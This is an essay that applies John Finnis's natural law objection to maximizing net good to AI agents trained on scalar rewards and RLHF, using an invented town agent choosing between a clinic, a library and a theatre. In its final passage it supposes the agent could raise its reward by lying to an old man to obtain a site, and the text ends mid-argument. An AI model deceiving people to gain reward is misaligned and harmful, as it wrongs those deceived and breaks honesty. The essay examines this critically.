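# The natural law objection to maximizing net good, applied to AI agents trained on a single reward

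## Basic goods, maximizing, and agents trained on reward

The natural law objection to maximizing net good holds that nobody can coherently aim at "the greatest net good", because the basic kinds of human good have no common measure. Its best-known proponent, the legal philosopher John Finnis, published it in 1980 as an argument about human choices. It may now also apply to many AI systems, because developers train them to maximize a single number.

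### The new natural law theorists

Natural law ethics, in the tradition of Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas, grounds morality in human nature and human flourishing. It starts from goods such as health, knowledge and friendship, which make up a flourishing life and give people reasons to act. Shea (2022), in *Value Comparability in Natural Law Ethics*, divides its present-day defenders into two camps. Classical natural lawyers, among them Ralph McInerny, Alasdair MacIntyre and David Oderberg, typically rank goods based on an account of human nature, with the goods of the intellect at the top.

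New natural law theory began in the 1960s with Germain Grisez's rereading of Aquinas. Finnis and Joseph Boyle developed it with him, and the three published a joint statement, *Practical Principles, Moral Truth, and Ultimate Ends*, in 1987. Robert George and Christopher Tollefsen joined the group later. Its members think people can see that knowledge is worth having without first working out a theory of human nature, and they deny that the basic goods are ranked.

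Finnis's main book is *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980, second edition 2011). It contains a list of seven basic goods:

- Life, which takes in health and every other aspect of bodily vitality.
- Knowledge, wanted for its own sake and not for what it is useful for.
- Play, meaning any performance that people enjoy for the sake of performing it.
- Aesthetic experience, the appreciation of beauty in art or in nature.
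- Sociability, which runs from minimal peace between strangers up to full friendship.
- Practical reasonableness, the use of one's own intelligence in choosing what to do and how to live.
- "Religion", in quotation marks because Finnis uses the word loosely, for a concern with the order of the universe and its origin, if it has one. He finds a trace of it even in the atheist Sartre's sense of responsibility.

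He does not claim to have proved any of this. He reports that anthropological surveys find a concern for truth, friendship, play and some form of religion in every society, but he treats the surveys as reminders of what people can value, since he holds that no fact about what people do value entails that it is good. Instead, he asks the reader whether each candidate is not a good in itself. He has a stronger argument only for knowledge, which is that a person who seriously asserts that knowledge is not worth having evidently thinks this truth is worth knowing and telling. In the 2011 postscript he concedes that no such argument is available for the other goods.

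Finnis calls the seven goods basic because each is as self-evidently good as any other and none is merely a part of another or a means to it. Money is not basic, because people want it for what it buys, and neither is courage, which is a way of pursuing goods. Most of the later dispute concerns his further claim that each basic good can reasonably look like the most important thing there is when a person attends to it. To someone drowning, life looks most important, and games and scholarship look like optional extras. To someone absorbed in research, staying alive can look like a mere precondition for finding things out. Finnis concludes that the seven goods have no objective order of importance. A scholar can therefore reasonably decide to put knowledge first in her own life for forty years without knowledge being worth more than medicine.

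In the postscript, Finnis qualifies this a little by denying only that there is a *single* objective hierarchy. Life comes first in the sense that the other goods depend on it, while practical reasonableness comes first in the sense that it directs the pursuit of the rest. He never attached special importance to there being seven basic goods, and in later essays he adds marriage to the list, widens play to include skilful work, and counts the appreciation of beauty as a kind of knowledge.

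The basic goods are "pre-moral". In *Introduction to New Natural Law Theory*, Tollefsen explains that morality enters only when a person deliberates and chooses among them. Knowledge is good for a swindler as well as for a saint. What either of them may do to get it is a separate question, which consequentialists answer by asking which act would produce the most net good.

### Consequentialism

Consequentialism is the view that one ought to choose the option whose consequences contain the most net good, meaning the good that remains after subtracting the bad. The most familiar version is classic utilitarianism, whose founder, Jeremy Bentham, counted pleasure as the good and pain as the bad. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a classic utilitarian thinks that breaking a promise is wrong because of its later effects on other people, not because of the promise itself. Some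 consequentialists apply the test of net good to each act separately, while others ask which rule would produce the most net good if people adopted it. Finnis rejects both versions and calls the instruction to maximize senseless, not just impractical.

An older entry, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* (2003), defines consequentialism more broadly as the view that normative properties, such as being right or wrong, depend only on consequences. This definition does not require adding goods up. A consequentialist could judge one outcome better than another without having any unit of goodness, so an objection to summing goods does not automatically apply to every consequentialist.

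### Incommensurable and incomparable

Two goods are incommensurable if no common unit can measure both. The idea comes from Greek mathematics, where the Pythagoreans found that no ratio of whole numbers expresses the diagonal of a square in terms of its side. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, points out that this was not a true case of incommensurability, because the real numbers put both lengths on one scale. A failure to find a common measure may therefore only show that the wrong kind of number was used.

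Chang distinguishes two kinds of scale that have units. A yardstick has a meaningful zero, so a two-foot stick is twice as long as a one-foot stick. The Fahrenheit scale has no meaningful zero, so although boiling water is 180 degrees hotter than ice, 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. If pleasure and fairness are incommensurable, neither kind of scale fits them, and it makes no sense to call fairness twenty units more valuable than pleasure, or three times as valuable.

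Two options are incomparable if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. This is a stronger claim than incommensurability, as an example that Shea uses shows. A person with a sudden, life-threatening illness has to choose between dinner with a friend and a trip to the hospital. Friendship and health are incommensurable because no unit measures both, but the options are comparable because going to the hospital is plainly better for that person.

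Now suppose the person is well and is choosing between the same dinner and an evening swim. There is again no common unit, but this time many people would hesitate to call either evening better, or to call the two exactly equal. If that hesitation reflects a fact about the two evenings, and not just a need to think harder, then the options are incomparable as well as incommensurable.

According to Shea, all natural lawyers accept that the basic goods are incommensurable, but they disagree about whether the goods are comparable. New natural lawyers hold that they are not, either as general kinds or in particular instances, such as this board game and that workout. Shea sides with the classical natural lawyers and uses the hospital case to argue against the new ones. He claims only that some goods are comparable in some circumstances, other things being equal. Following Chang, he also holds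 that things can be compared only in some respect, which here is how much each option contributes to the person's flourishing.

Writers use "incommensurable" in different senses. Finnis uses it both to deny that goods share a common yardstick and to deny that one good is more important than another. The glossary that accompanies Tollefsen's essay explicitly combines the two denials. Andersson and Hsieh (2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, reserve the word for options that are not equally good though neither is better, which is what "incomparable" means here. They do so partly to leave room for Chang's proposal that such options can still be compared by a fourth relation, parity.

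### Utility functions

Decision theorists start from preference, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* treats as a relation that orders options. A utility function assigns higher numbers to preferred outcomes. It exists only if the preferences satisfy certain axioms, and it need not measure any quantity. If someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent those preferences, and as long as no risk is involved, so do 100, 2 and 1. Arbital's *Utility function* warns that expected utility theory is entirely different from utilitarianism, despite the similar name.

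### Training on a reward

Reinforcement learning is a method of training a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes a situation, acts, and receives a scalar reward, which is a single number measuring how well it did. A chess program might receive 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent's internal parameters to make actions that led to high reward more likely, and the cycle repeats, often millions of times.

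In the standard formulation, training searches for the policy (the agent's rule for picking actions) that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and E is the average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probability.

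A scalar reward is a single number. The designer of a delivery robot may care about both speed and not knocking people over, but the algorithm needs one score, so the designer has to fix beforehand how many seconds saved would make up for a collision. Every such design sets a rate of exchange between goals, even when nobody has thought hard about it.

A designer can write down the reward for chess or delivery times, but no one knows how to write a formula for the qualities that people want in a written answer, such as honesty or tact. The usual solution is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes as replacing hand-written reward functions with learned preference models. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out the procedure for language models. The language model produces two answers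 to the same query, and a human annotator picks the better one. Developers use a large collection of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a number. They fit it with a statistical formula for paired comparisons, so that answers that annotators tend to prefer get higher numbers. Then they train the language model by reinforcement learning, with that number as the reward.

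Annotators judge which of two answers is better, without having to say how good either one is. Fitting the reward model to these judgments turns them into numerical scores. The reward model then replaces the annotators in the second stage of training, which requires far more judgments than people could supply at reasonable cost.

In the common version, developers also penalize the language model for drifting too far from its starting behaviour, so it maximizes reward minus a penalty. Some developers have an AI system, rather than people, do the comparing. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the technique, also covers direct-alignment algorithms, which optimize the language model on the pairwise choices without first building a reward model. Where a program can check success, for instance by running tests on code, developers often skip human comparisons and reward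 the result of the check.

### A town's grant

Suppose a small town receives a grant for one building. The council leaves the decision to an AI agent, a language model with access to the town's records and the authority to sign contracts. The agent can build a clinic, which serves life, a library, which serves knowledge, or a theatre, which serves aesthetic experience. During training it drew up many plans for buildings like these, and a reward model gave 7.2 to plans like the clinic, 6.9 to plans like the library and 6.1 to plans like the theatre (invented figures). Training made the higher-scoring plans more likely, so the agent builds the clinic.

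If two builders offer the same clinic at different prices, the agent should take the cheaper offer, and Finnis accepts cost-benefit reasoning of that sort. But he would object to treating the gap of 0.3 between the clinic and the library as an amount of good.

The example is simplified, since people make friends in libraries and learn things in theatres. It also uses Finnis's 1980 list of basic goods. His later list treats appreciating beauty as a kind of knowledge, so on that list the library and the theatre serve the same basic good. He still does not think the choice between them can be made by measurement, because in the postscript he extends incommensurability to options within a single good.

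## Finnis's argument that maximizing net good is senseless

Finnis argues against maximizing net good in section V.6 of *Natural Law and Natural Rights*. He endorses efficiency as one requirement of practical reasonableness among several, but attacks people who would make it the supreme one. In particular, he attacks the instruction to choose the act or rule that will yield "the greatest net good on the whole and in the long run". He calls this instruction senseless more than false, and says the same of "best consequences", "lesser evil" and "smallest net harm".

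The verdict covers moral questions only. Finnis allows calculation where, as with the two builders, a market supplies prices, or where somebody is comparing ways to reach a fixed objective. His core argument runs as follows:

1. To follow the instruction, a person must measure the goods in each option and add them up.
2. People could do this only if human beings had one well-defined goal, or if their different goals shared a common factor such as the satisfaction of desire.
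3. Human beings do not have one goal.
4. Their goals do not share a common factor of the required kind.
5. So "greatest net good" has no definite meaning that could settle a moral question.

### One goal or one common factor

Finnis spends little time on the idea of a single goal, which he thinks only "an inhumane fanatic" could accept. The only serious candidate he considers is the religious view that people exist for the glory of God. He suggests in reply that God's glory might appear in any of the many forms of human flourishing, all of them equally fundamental. A believer who agreed would have a single goal, but it would not help them choose between medicine and scholarship. A classical natural lawyer who ranks intellectual goods above the rest would disagree, so the reply depends on Finnis's earlier claim that the goods have no ranking. Few consequentialists say that everyone has one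 goal, so the idea that people's different goals share a common factor matters more.

If satisfied desire is the common factor, every desire has the same initial claim to satisfaction. Finnis asks what reason anyone could have for giving the desire to keep people ignorant the same claim as the love of knowledge. He asks the same about desires for pain, death and the destruction of others. A consequentialist might exclude those desires by calling the people who have them mentally sick. Finnis thinks "sick" is often a disguised moral judgment, which the consequentialist did not reach by adding up satisfactions.

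That is a good point against anyone who excludes the sadist's desire while claiming that satisfaction is the only standard. It does not work against a consequentialist who counts the sadist's satisfaction in full and expects the victims' suffering to outweigh it. Finnis finds this position incredible, but that does not make it senseless.

He also argues that the desires left after this sifting differ in kind. A person can compare her desire for a cup of tea now with her desire for a cup of coffee, but Finnis does not see how she could compare either with her desire to be a fine scholar or a true friend.

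It may also be impossible to subtract pain from pleasure. Someone who talks of net enjoyment assumes that the two lie on a single scale, as cold and heat do, which Finnis calls quite implausible. He points out that some consequentialists have set out to maximize enjoyment and others to minimize pain, and that negative utilitarians disregard good results altogether and look only for the least evil. Suppose a festival would give a thousand people a pleasant evening and leave one person with a broken leg. To calculate the net good, we would need to know how many pleasant evenings equal one broken leg, whereas a negative utilitarian would cancel the festival. The existence of negative utilitarians is weak evidence against a single scale, though, because another theorist could still maintain that the exchange rate exists and is hard to find.

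Finnis's list of two leaves out a third possibility. The goods might differ in kind and yet all contain some amount of goodness, so that an option with friendship could have more goodness than one with knowledge. His comparison with the page, the number and the book is his answer to this.

### The page, the number and the book

Finnis compares trying to add up human goods to trying to add the size of the page, the number six and the mass of the book. All three are quantities, and a person can sensibly ask "how much?" of each, but they have no total. Similarly, a person can ask of each basic good whether it is something she should be getting, doing or being. That makes them all goods, but it doesn't give them a common measure.

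The objection that anyone can produce a total by picking units and ignoring the labels fails because the comparison between totals can depend on the units picked. Finnis anticipates this objection, noting that the number of square inches in the page might be six times the number of ounces in the book, or some quite different multiple in metric units. In an invented example, one book has pages of 50 square inches and weighs 20 ounces, while another has pages of 40 square inches and weighs 32 ounces. Adding the page area, the weight and the number six gives 76 for the first book and 78 for the second. With the weight in pounds, the totals are 57.25 and 48, so the first book has the larger total.

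This is why Finnis says that adopting a system of weights and measures is nothing like carrying out a computation in that system. Which book ranks higher depends on the units, and we can't choose the units by computing a sum, because every sum already uses some units.

He thinks commitments make goods comparable, as units make the books comparable. Someone who has decided to become a scholar can often measure the advantages and disadvantages of a particular job or project, because that decision settled how much each consideration counts. A town council that has resolved to put health first for ten years could rank building plans by how well they serve health, and might even find a best one, but it did not reach the resolution itself by calculation. Finnis does not think this makes such commitments blind or arbitrary, because other requirements of practical reasonableness, such as impartiality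 between persons, still limit which ones a reasonable person may adopt.

The comparison is too weak to support Finnis's conclusion. In her *Introduction* to a 1997 collection on incommensurability, Chang applies her point about respects to quantities too. One rod can be greater than another in length, mass or conductivity, but it cannot simply be greater. The size of a page and the mass of a book have no shared respect in which one could be greater, so the question of which is greater does not arise. Chang distinguishes such cases from those where people do have a respect in mind, but neither item is better in that respect and the two are not equal. If Shea is right that contribution to a person's flourishing is such a respect, then a clinic and a library, unlike the page's size and the book's mass, share a respect in which one could be better.

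Chang thinks utilitarians can probably do without a common unit, because people can rank options without one. They would face a serious problem only if options could not be compared at all.

Finnis's comparison with the page, the number and the book supports some of his verdicts better than others. "Net good" needs units, because nobody can subtract a harm from a benefit without them. "Best consequences" needs only an ordering of whole outcomes, and the comparison gives no reason to think such an ordering is impossible. To rule it out, Finnis has to rely on his claim that no basic good is more important than any other, and philosophers dispute whether having several basic goods makes options incomparable.

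### What a maximizer would still have to decide

Suppose that goods could be added after all. Finnis argues that the instruction to maximize would still not tell anyone what to do.

One of Finnis's objections is that the instruction to maximize net good does not say whose good to maximize. According to Finnis, Bentham wavered for sixty years over whether his utilitarianism aimed at his own happiness or everybody's. A consequentialist may happen to care about everyone, but Finnis thinks the method gives no grounds for criticizing someone who maximizes only her own happiness.

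Maximizing net good also leaves open how the good should be spread. Finnis lists four readings of "maximized good": the largest total, the largest average, the most for those who are worst off, and equal amounts for everyone. A different outcome can be best under each reading. The table gives four possible futures for a small settlement, with invented amounts of good for each resident.

| Future | Good for each resident | Total | Average | Worst off |
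|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 9, 9, 1 | 28 | 7 | 1 |
| B | 14, 2 | 16 | 8 | 2 |
| C | 8, 5, 4 | 17 | 5.7 | 4 |
| D | 3, 3, 3 | 9 | 3 | 3 |

A has the largest total and B the largest average. C's worst-off resident is better off than the worst-off resident of any of the others. D is the only equal one, though every resident of C has more than anyone in D. Finnis compares a principle like "the greatest good of the greatest number" with a prize for writing "the most essays in the shortest time". If one person turns up tomorrow with three essays and another turns up in a week with twelve, nobody can say who has won. If the organizers announced that they meant essays per day, the first person would win, but that would be a new rule.

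A careful consequentialist can choose one reading of "maximize net good", as most do, and the instruction then has a definite meaning. Finnis replies that nobody can have a *consequentialist* reason for preferring one reading to another. That seems right, but it is a weak objection. A utilitarian may choose the total because she thinks each person's good matters equally, and take that as a starting point, much as Finnis takes the worth of knowledge as one. Finnis himself concludes from these charges that the ambition to maximize cannot be a *sufficient* principle of practical reasoning. A principle can be insufficient and still make sense, so these charges would not replace his main argument if it failed.

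Finnis also complains that the available alternatives are innumerable, so an honest calculation would never end.

### Senseless, not just unworkable

That last complaint sounds practical, and consequentialists have a standard reply. People lack the time and information to calculate everything, they say, but this shows only that people should use rules of thumb. The greatest net good would still exist, and a better-informed calculator would get closer to it.

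Finnis grants that the method is unworkable, "notoriously so", but his objection is that it is senseless. Counting the grains of sand on a beach is unworkable, because there is a number but we cannot reach it. Adding the area of a page to the mass of a book is senseless, and a faster computer or a more accurate balance would not help. If Finnis is right about goods, the council could keep learning about a clinic and a library without ever being able to add their goods into a total.

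He still has to explain why sensible people think they are performing such calculations. In *Natural Law and Natural Rights* he suggests that they have already set their hearts on something, such as ending a war or raising national wealth by collectivizing farms. They dwell on the good consequences of getting it and the bad consequences of failing, so the calculation favours it. Anybody could reverse the result by dwelling on other consequences, such as what the victims' lives might have been.

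Grisez (1977), in *Choice and Consequentialism*, had already made a similar argument, calling consequentialism "quite literally meaningless" because "greater good" refers to nothing until a person has chosen. On his account, her commitments then give each good a weight for her, and "the greater good" comes to mean whatever anyone with her commitments would prefer. She mistakes this preference for a fact that any unprejudiced person could see. Grisez allows that upright people say things like "the benefit doesn't seem to me to outweigh the harm", but he thinks they have reached a moral judgment by intuition and are putting it in the language of calculation, partly because technical thinking is so common in commercial societies.

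The 1977 paper is a short restatement of a longer piece. According to *Moral Absolutes vs. Utilitarianism/Consequentialism/Proportionalism*, an annotated list of Grisez's papers, he wrote the longer piece in 1975 for a volume that never found a publisher. He revised it as *Against Consequentialism* (1978), and where the two versions differ, the later article gives his more considered view. Finnis cites it for the observation that after someone chooses, the reasons for the chosen option usually seem to outweigh the others. On this account, the choice produces the feeling of having found the weightier option.

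This diagnosis may well describe how many people reason, but it is hard to test. Someone who had weighed benefit against harm would say the same thing as someone who was rationalizing an intuition. People also rationalize with every other moral method, including appeals to conscience. So the diagnosis would explain the appeal of consequentialism if the argument about measurement succeeds, but it adds little support to that argument.

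### The shortest and most romantic novel

In *Natural Law and Legal Reasoning* (1990), Finnis applied the argument to courts. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin had claimed that most hard cases have one right answer, which an ideal judge could find. This judge assesses each possible answer by how well it fits existing statutes and precedents and how morally sound it is. Finnis replied that looking for the right answer in a hard case is like looking for the American novel that is "most romantic and shortest". Even a judge with superhuman powers could not sensibly search for the right answer, so the problem again does not come from human limitations.

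Four invented novels will do for an example, with a critic's score for romance out of ten.

| Novel | Pages | Romance |
|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 4 |
| B | 200 | 6 |
| C | 350 | 9 |
| D | 400 | 3 |

Novel A is the shortest and novel C is the most romantic, so no novel is both. Finnis defines a hard case the same way, as one where several answers break no rule and the two criteria rank them differently. He says a case is not hard if one answer ranks first on both criteria.

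Dworkin at one stage proposed a threshold, under which the right answer is the morally soundest of those that fit existing law adequately. Finnis compares this to looking for the most romantic novel among those that are short "enough". With a limit of 150 pages the winner is A, with 250 it is B, and with 360 it is C, so the choice of limit determines the winner. Finnis argues that any attempt to find the *right* limit would bring back both criteria and the original problem. A court can settle the matter by laying down a limit, but that choice would be a convention, like measuring in pounds rather than ounces.

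Dworkin later spoke of balancing the two considerations. Finnis answers that without a common measure, "balance" can only mean keeping all the relevant factors in mind and then choosing or, in the highest court, hearing the arguments and then voting.

He also says that hard cases produce intransitivity, which he thinks theorists of rational choice admit their theories cannot handle. Transitivity is the assumption that whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. In his example, answer A beats B on legal fit, B beats C on legal fit, and C beats A on moral soundness. This apparent circle arises only because he judges the first two pairs on fit and the third on soundness. The novels follow the same pattern. By length alone A beats B and C, and by romance alone C beats the other two. If a novel has to win on both counts to be better overall, then A, B and C are unranked.

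"Better on both counts" is transitive. If one novel is shorter and more romantic than a second, and the second is shorter and more romantic than a third, then the first is shorter and more romantic than the third. Preferences can be circular when there are three criteria and the option ahead on most of them wins, but Finnis uses only two. His example instead violates completeness, the assumption that a person comparing any two options either prefers one or is indifferent between them.

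The mistake does not damage his conclusion that there is no sufficient reason to call A better overall than C, C better than A, or B better than either, because missing rankings are enough to support it. They are also a problem for the decision theorists he is criticizing, because a utility function gives every option a number, and for any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal.

In *Incommensurable Values, Rational Choice, and Moral Absolutes*, a comment on Finnis's paper, Luban (1990) agrees that the values at stake are incommensurable, though for somewhat different reasons. But he denies that this always leaves a choice undecidable. For example, Novel D is longer and less romantic than each of the others, so a reader who wants romance and brevity can reject it without knowing how many pages one point of romance is worth.

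### Dominant options

An option dominates another if it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. Finnis accepted a version of this idea in 1980, writing that a remedy that relieves pain and also heals is preferable to one that only relieves pain. He was less careful in the circulated text of his 1990 paper, where he wrote that human persons "cannot be weighed and balanced", and that a morally significant choice would be impossible if someone could show one option to be best on a single scale that ranked them all.

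He then added footnotes in square brackets. In one he calls the remark about persons "a little too blunt", since one of the options concerning persons can be dominant. In another he says he put the point about a single scale too strongly, because one dominant option is enough to leave no choice to make on rational grounds, even if nobody can rank the remaining options against one another. He also concedes that a person might act against the better reasons from a non-rational motive such as fear of pain.

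An option can be the best even when there is no common unit for measuring the goods at stake. Suppose a lifeboat can take a route that saves three sailors, or a route that saves the same three and a fourth, with no extra harm or risk to anybody. The crew can see that the second route is better without knowing what a life is worth. But if one route saves the three sailors and the other saves only the fourth, neither outcome contains the other, so dominance does not show which route is better.

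Boyle, Grisez and Finnis (1990) repeat the concession in *Incoherence and Consequentialism (or Proportionalism)*, a reply to Robert McKim and Peter Simpson. McKim and Simpson had imagined a utilitarian called Jane, who buys a second house although she judges that giving the money to the poor would do more good. Boyle, Grisez and Finnis accept calculation as a preliminary step that rules out options offering nothing the best option lacks. But they argue that it doesn't rule out Jane's house, which might bring family holidays and closer ties with her children, benefits that are not part of the good her gift would do. They conclude that giving the money away is not the "unqualifiedly" greater good, however many people it saves.

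A consequentialist will probably object to how Boyle and colleagues use "greater". In their sense, an unqualifiedly greater good includes whatever it is greater than, and they say this follows from the logic of commensuration. Ordinary measurement does not work that way. Ten kilograms of rice is heavier than five kilograms of sugar but contains no sugar. A utilitarian can admit that Jane's family would lose something real that the gift does not replace, and still maintain that the gift does more good. Defining "greater" by inclusion assumes that an outcome with an irreplaceable loss cannot contain a greater amount of good, which is the point in dispute.

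Grisez and Finnis make a separate argument from free choice, which Luban rejects. They argue that if one option plainly held the greater good, nobody would have a reason to choose any other, and a moral "ought" would have nothing left to direct.

### The 2011 postscript

Reviewing the book for its second edition, Finnis found much to correct but wrote that section V.6 "can stand". He complained that readers had neglected its list of reasonable comparisons, and referred them to a book on nuclear deterrence he wrote with Boyle and Grisez, which lists further ways people can reasonably speak of a "greater good" or a "lesser evil". Some of these uses are not moral. In the others, the speaker has already worked out which choice is right and calls it the greater good for that reason.

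By contrast, Finnis thought the next section of the book needed substantial correction, though he kept its conclusion that nobody may intentionally kill an innocent person, even to save several hostages. That conclusion depends on V.6, because his reason for it is that no one can rationally judge the rescue to be the greater good, so only feeling could lead someone to prefer the killing. For this argument to work, Finnis has to show that the options are incomparable, not only that they lack a common unit of measurement. If people can rank outcomes without measuring them, as Chang says, someone could have a reason to think the rescue better even though the goods can't be added up.

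## The argument applied to agents trained on a single reward

Finnis wrote against an instruction that philosophers give to people. A developer who trains an agent on a scalar reward gives it something like the same instruction, because training pushes the agent towards whatever earns the highest total. The objection to doing so runs as follows:

1. A scalar reward gives a number to every plan that training scores, so it places all of them on one scale.
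2. The basic goods have no common scale.
3. So when two plans serve different basic goods, the gap between their rewards does not measure how much more good one of them does.
4. The gap must come from somewhere else, namely the commitments of the people who designed the reward or compared the plans.
5. So an agent trained to get as much reward as possible acts on those people's commitments, and nobody can defend its choices by saying that they produce the greatest net good.

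The third step requires only that the goods be incommensurable. Someone who is sure that the town needs a clinic more than a theatre can accept this step, because a reward can rank two plans correctly without measuring anything.

The invented scores for the town's buildings were 7.2 for the clinic and 6.9 for the library. Under the usual formula for paired comparisons, a gap of 0.3 means that annotators would pick the clinic about 57 per cent of the time. The gap measures annotators' preferences well enough.

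Training needs more than a ranking of outcomes, because it adds up the rewards from successive steps and averages them over chance. Suppose the agent can build the library for certain, for a reward of 6.9, or attempt a clinic that may fall through, for a reward of 7.2 if it is built and 0 if it is not. The clinic has the higher expected reward only if its chance of success is above 6.9/7.2, or about 96 per cent. A councillor who ranks the clinic above the library has not committed herself to that threshold or any other. Consequentialists who only rank outcomes can avoid Finnis's comparison with the page, the number and the book, but a method that adds rewards cannot avoid it as easily.

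### A reconstruction

These five steps are a reconstruction. Several writers on AI have argued along similar lines, but they start from other philosophers.

In *The Specification Trap* (2026), Spizzirri starts from Isaiah Berlin's view that liberty, equality, mercy and other fundamental values have no common measure. Spizzirri concludes that no correct weights exist for developers to find, so better data would not help. Tasioulas comes closer to Finnis in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022). His elements of well-being include understanding, friendship and play, and he thinks their incommensurability casts doubt on any function that picks out the single best option. For example, he says teaching may suit someone better than surgery without any one profession being best for them. He cites Joseph Raz, whom Finnis credited in 1990 with reaching some similar conclusions. In *AI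 Ethics with Aristotle* (2024), Ober and Tasioulas recommend the ethics of Aristotle, with whom the whole tradition began, as the best framework for AI.

Allan McCay has written on the problem since 2018, and in *An Incommensurability Benchmark* he credits the Australian judge and philosopher David Hodgson. In *Apples and oranges* (2025), he argues that incommensurability may slow the automation of legal work and make alignment harder. He also thinks a system that cannot rationally resolve conflicts between incommensurable values would be only "super-ish", short of true superintelligence. Finnis would probably disagree with that, because if even a superhuman judge could find no best answer in a hard case, a machine's failure to find one would not show a lack of intelligence.

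Other papers use incommensurability to criticize the formal models themselves. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) questions whether a utility or reward function can represent human preferences, and whether preferences adequately represent human values. *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth* (2025) argues that plural and conflicting values limit how fully AI can model ethics.

The closest thing to a natural law version of the argument is *Alignment to What*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. It says that human goods are plural, that attempts to rank them are contested, and that alignment should not mean optimizing for a list of specified values. But it derives what is good for people from human nature, much as we judge a heart defective if it fails to pump. That puts it closer to the classical natural law theorists than to Finnis.

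A new natural lawyer might also question the reconstruction, because Finnis holds that a choice is morally significant only when nothing but the choosing itself settles what is chosen. A trained program may never choose in that sense. The objection applies more clearly to the developers who train the agent and the council that gives it the decision.

### Definite goals

The objection does not apply to many AI systems, because Finnis exempts any "purely technical or technological task" with a single limited goal. In chess, for example, the rules define winning, so a reward of 1 for a win measures exactly what the program is meant to achieve.

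A route planner gets its goal from a driver who wants to arrive soon, and others have already decided the harder questions about how much risk is acceptable. Finnis uses the example of a speed limit. He thinks no reasoning could show that a community must accept the dangers of driving faster than ten miles an hour, and that a community that kept to ten and accepted the drawbacks could not be rationally criticized. But once law and custom have set a limit, drivers have a definite standard, and a planner can minimize travel time within it.

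The town's agent has no such goal, because the council never told it whether health matters more than learning. Whether the objection applies depends on the task. It applies when a language model chooses between a clinic and a library, but not when the same model repairs code until it passes a set of tests. A narrow system can fail too. Tasioulas criticizes a proposal to treat bail decisions as predictions of whether the accused will abscond or reoffend. This leaves out the gravity of the charge and the effect of detention on the accused's dependants, so even perfect predictions would settle only part of what the judge must decide.

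Spizzirri instead draws the line by how independently a system acts. On this view, a fixed specification is often adequate for a bounded tool that people monitor, but it becomes dangerous as systems gain autonomy. An agent that only advised the council would then be fairly safe, but on Finnis's view it would still have no basis for telling the council which building does the most good.

### The reward measures no amount of good

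The five steps support three complaints. The mildest is that the reward does not measure good, which is mostly a complaint about how people describe the result. If the council told residents that the clinic "does the most good" because it scored 7.2, the council would be misreporting a prediction about annotators.

The clinic may still be a reasonable choice. Finnis thinks a town could reasonably choose any of the three, so the lack of a common measure gives no reason to expect the agent to pick a bad one. A decision theorist would add that such numbers only represent choices and were never meant to measure good. That reply would answer this complaint but not the other two.

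Spizzirri makes the bolder claim that no consistent utility function can represent human values completely. A utility function must put all outcomes in one order, and Spizzirri reads Berlin as denying that this is possible. But people can rank some options that have no common unit, as in Shea's hospital case, so options can be incommensurable without being incomparable. Spizzirri doesn't defend the step from one to the other.

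Spizzirri anticipates a popular repair, giving the agent several scores instead of one. The agent would rate each plan separately for health, knowledge and beauty and discard any plan that another dominates. The clinic, the library and the theatre would probably all remain. The agent must then build one of them, and Spizzirri sees three ways to decide: using hidden weights, picking arbitrarily, or asking a human every time, which does not scale.

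Hidden weights would bring back the original problem. The other two look less bad on Finnis's view, since he thinks people often choose between reasonable options without a decisive reason, and that this is not irrational. Asking a human is easy for a town that puts up one building in a decade, but much harder for Spizzirri's own example, a content moderation system that has to balance free expression, safety, cultural sensitivity and accuracy.

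### Nobody with authority chose the weights

The second complaint is about where the weights came from. The weights are not necessarily arbitrary, because designers may have adopted their commitments as carefully as Finnis asks. Calling them arbitrary requires evidence about the particular designers, for example that they gave the matter no thought or favoured their own interests.

The charge that the annotators lacked authority is stronger. According to Finnis, communities put goods and risks on one scale by deciding to do so, and political authority exists so that they can act together without everyone agreeing. The speed limit binds drivers because their community adopted it, but the annotators who compared building plans for a software company were not deciding anything on the town's behalf.

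Tasioulas makes a similar complaint about AI in general, that corporate, bureaucratic or political elites often decide which values go into it, largely beyond democratic control. *Artificial Intelligence and the Common Good* reads Pope Leo XIV's encyclical as also holding that these systems reflect the assumptions of the people who design, finance, train and profit from them. The commentary places the encyclical in the natural law tradition, but its key category is the common good, not incommensurability.

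Finnis's account of fairness adds to the worry. To follow the Golden Rule, he says, a person has to know which burdens she would find too great, and she can know this only from her own feelings about goods and harms she has experienced or can imagine. Annotators can imagine living an hour from the nearest doctor, but they won't have to do it, and they may be judging hundreds of plans a day.

The council could remedy this complaint by setting the weights itself, or by asking the agent for its best plan of each kind and then voting. McCay suggests building models that recognize when they face a choice between incommensurable options, and such a model could hand the decision back. Tasioulas wants people to keep these decisions partly because choosing among reasonable options develops their tastes and characters.

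### Persons as quantities

The most serious complaint is that a maximizing agent treats every aspect of a person as a means to a larger total. Finnis holds that nobody may choose an act which in itself simply damages a basic good. Someone who does so, he says, treats an aspect of a person as an object of measurable worth, which enough other worth could outweigh. The rule does not forbid every act that leads to a loss. If the town builds the library, some residents will go without a nearby doctor, but their loss is a side effect that nobody chose as a means. The town could build any of the three buildings without breaking the rule.

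Now suppose that the best site for the clinic belongs to an old man who refuses to sell, and that the agent could get it by lying to him. The better site adds 0.5 to the plan's reward and the lie subtracts 0.4. The plan with the lie therefore scores 7.3, higher than the honest plan's 7.2.

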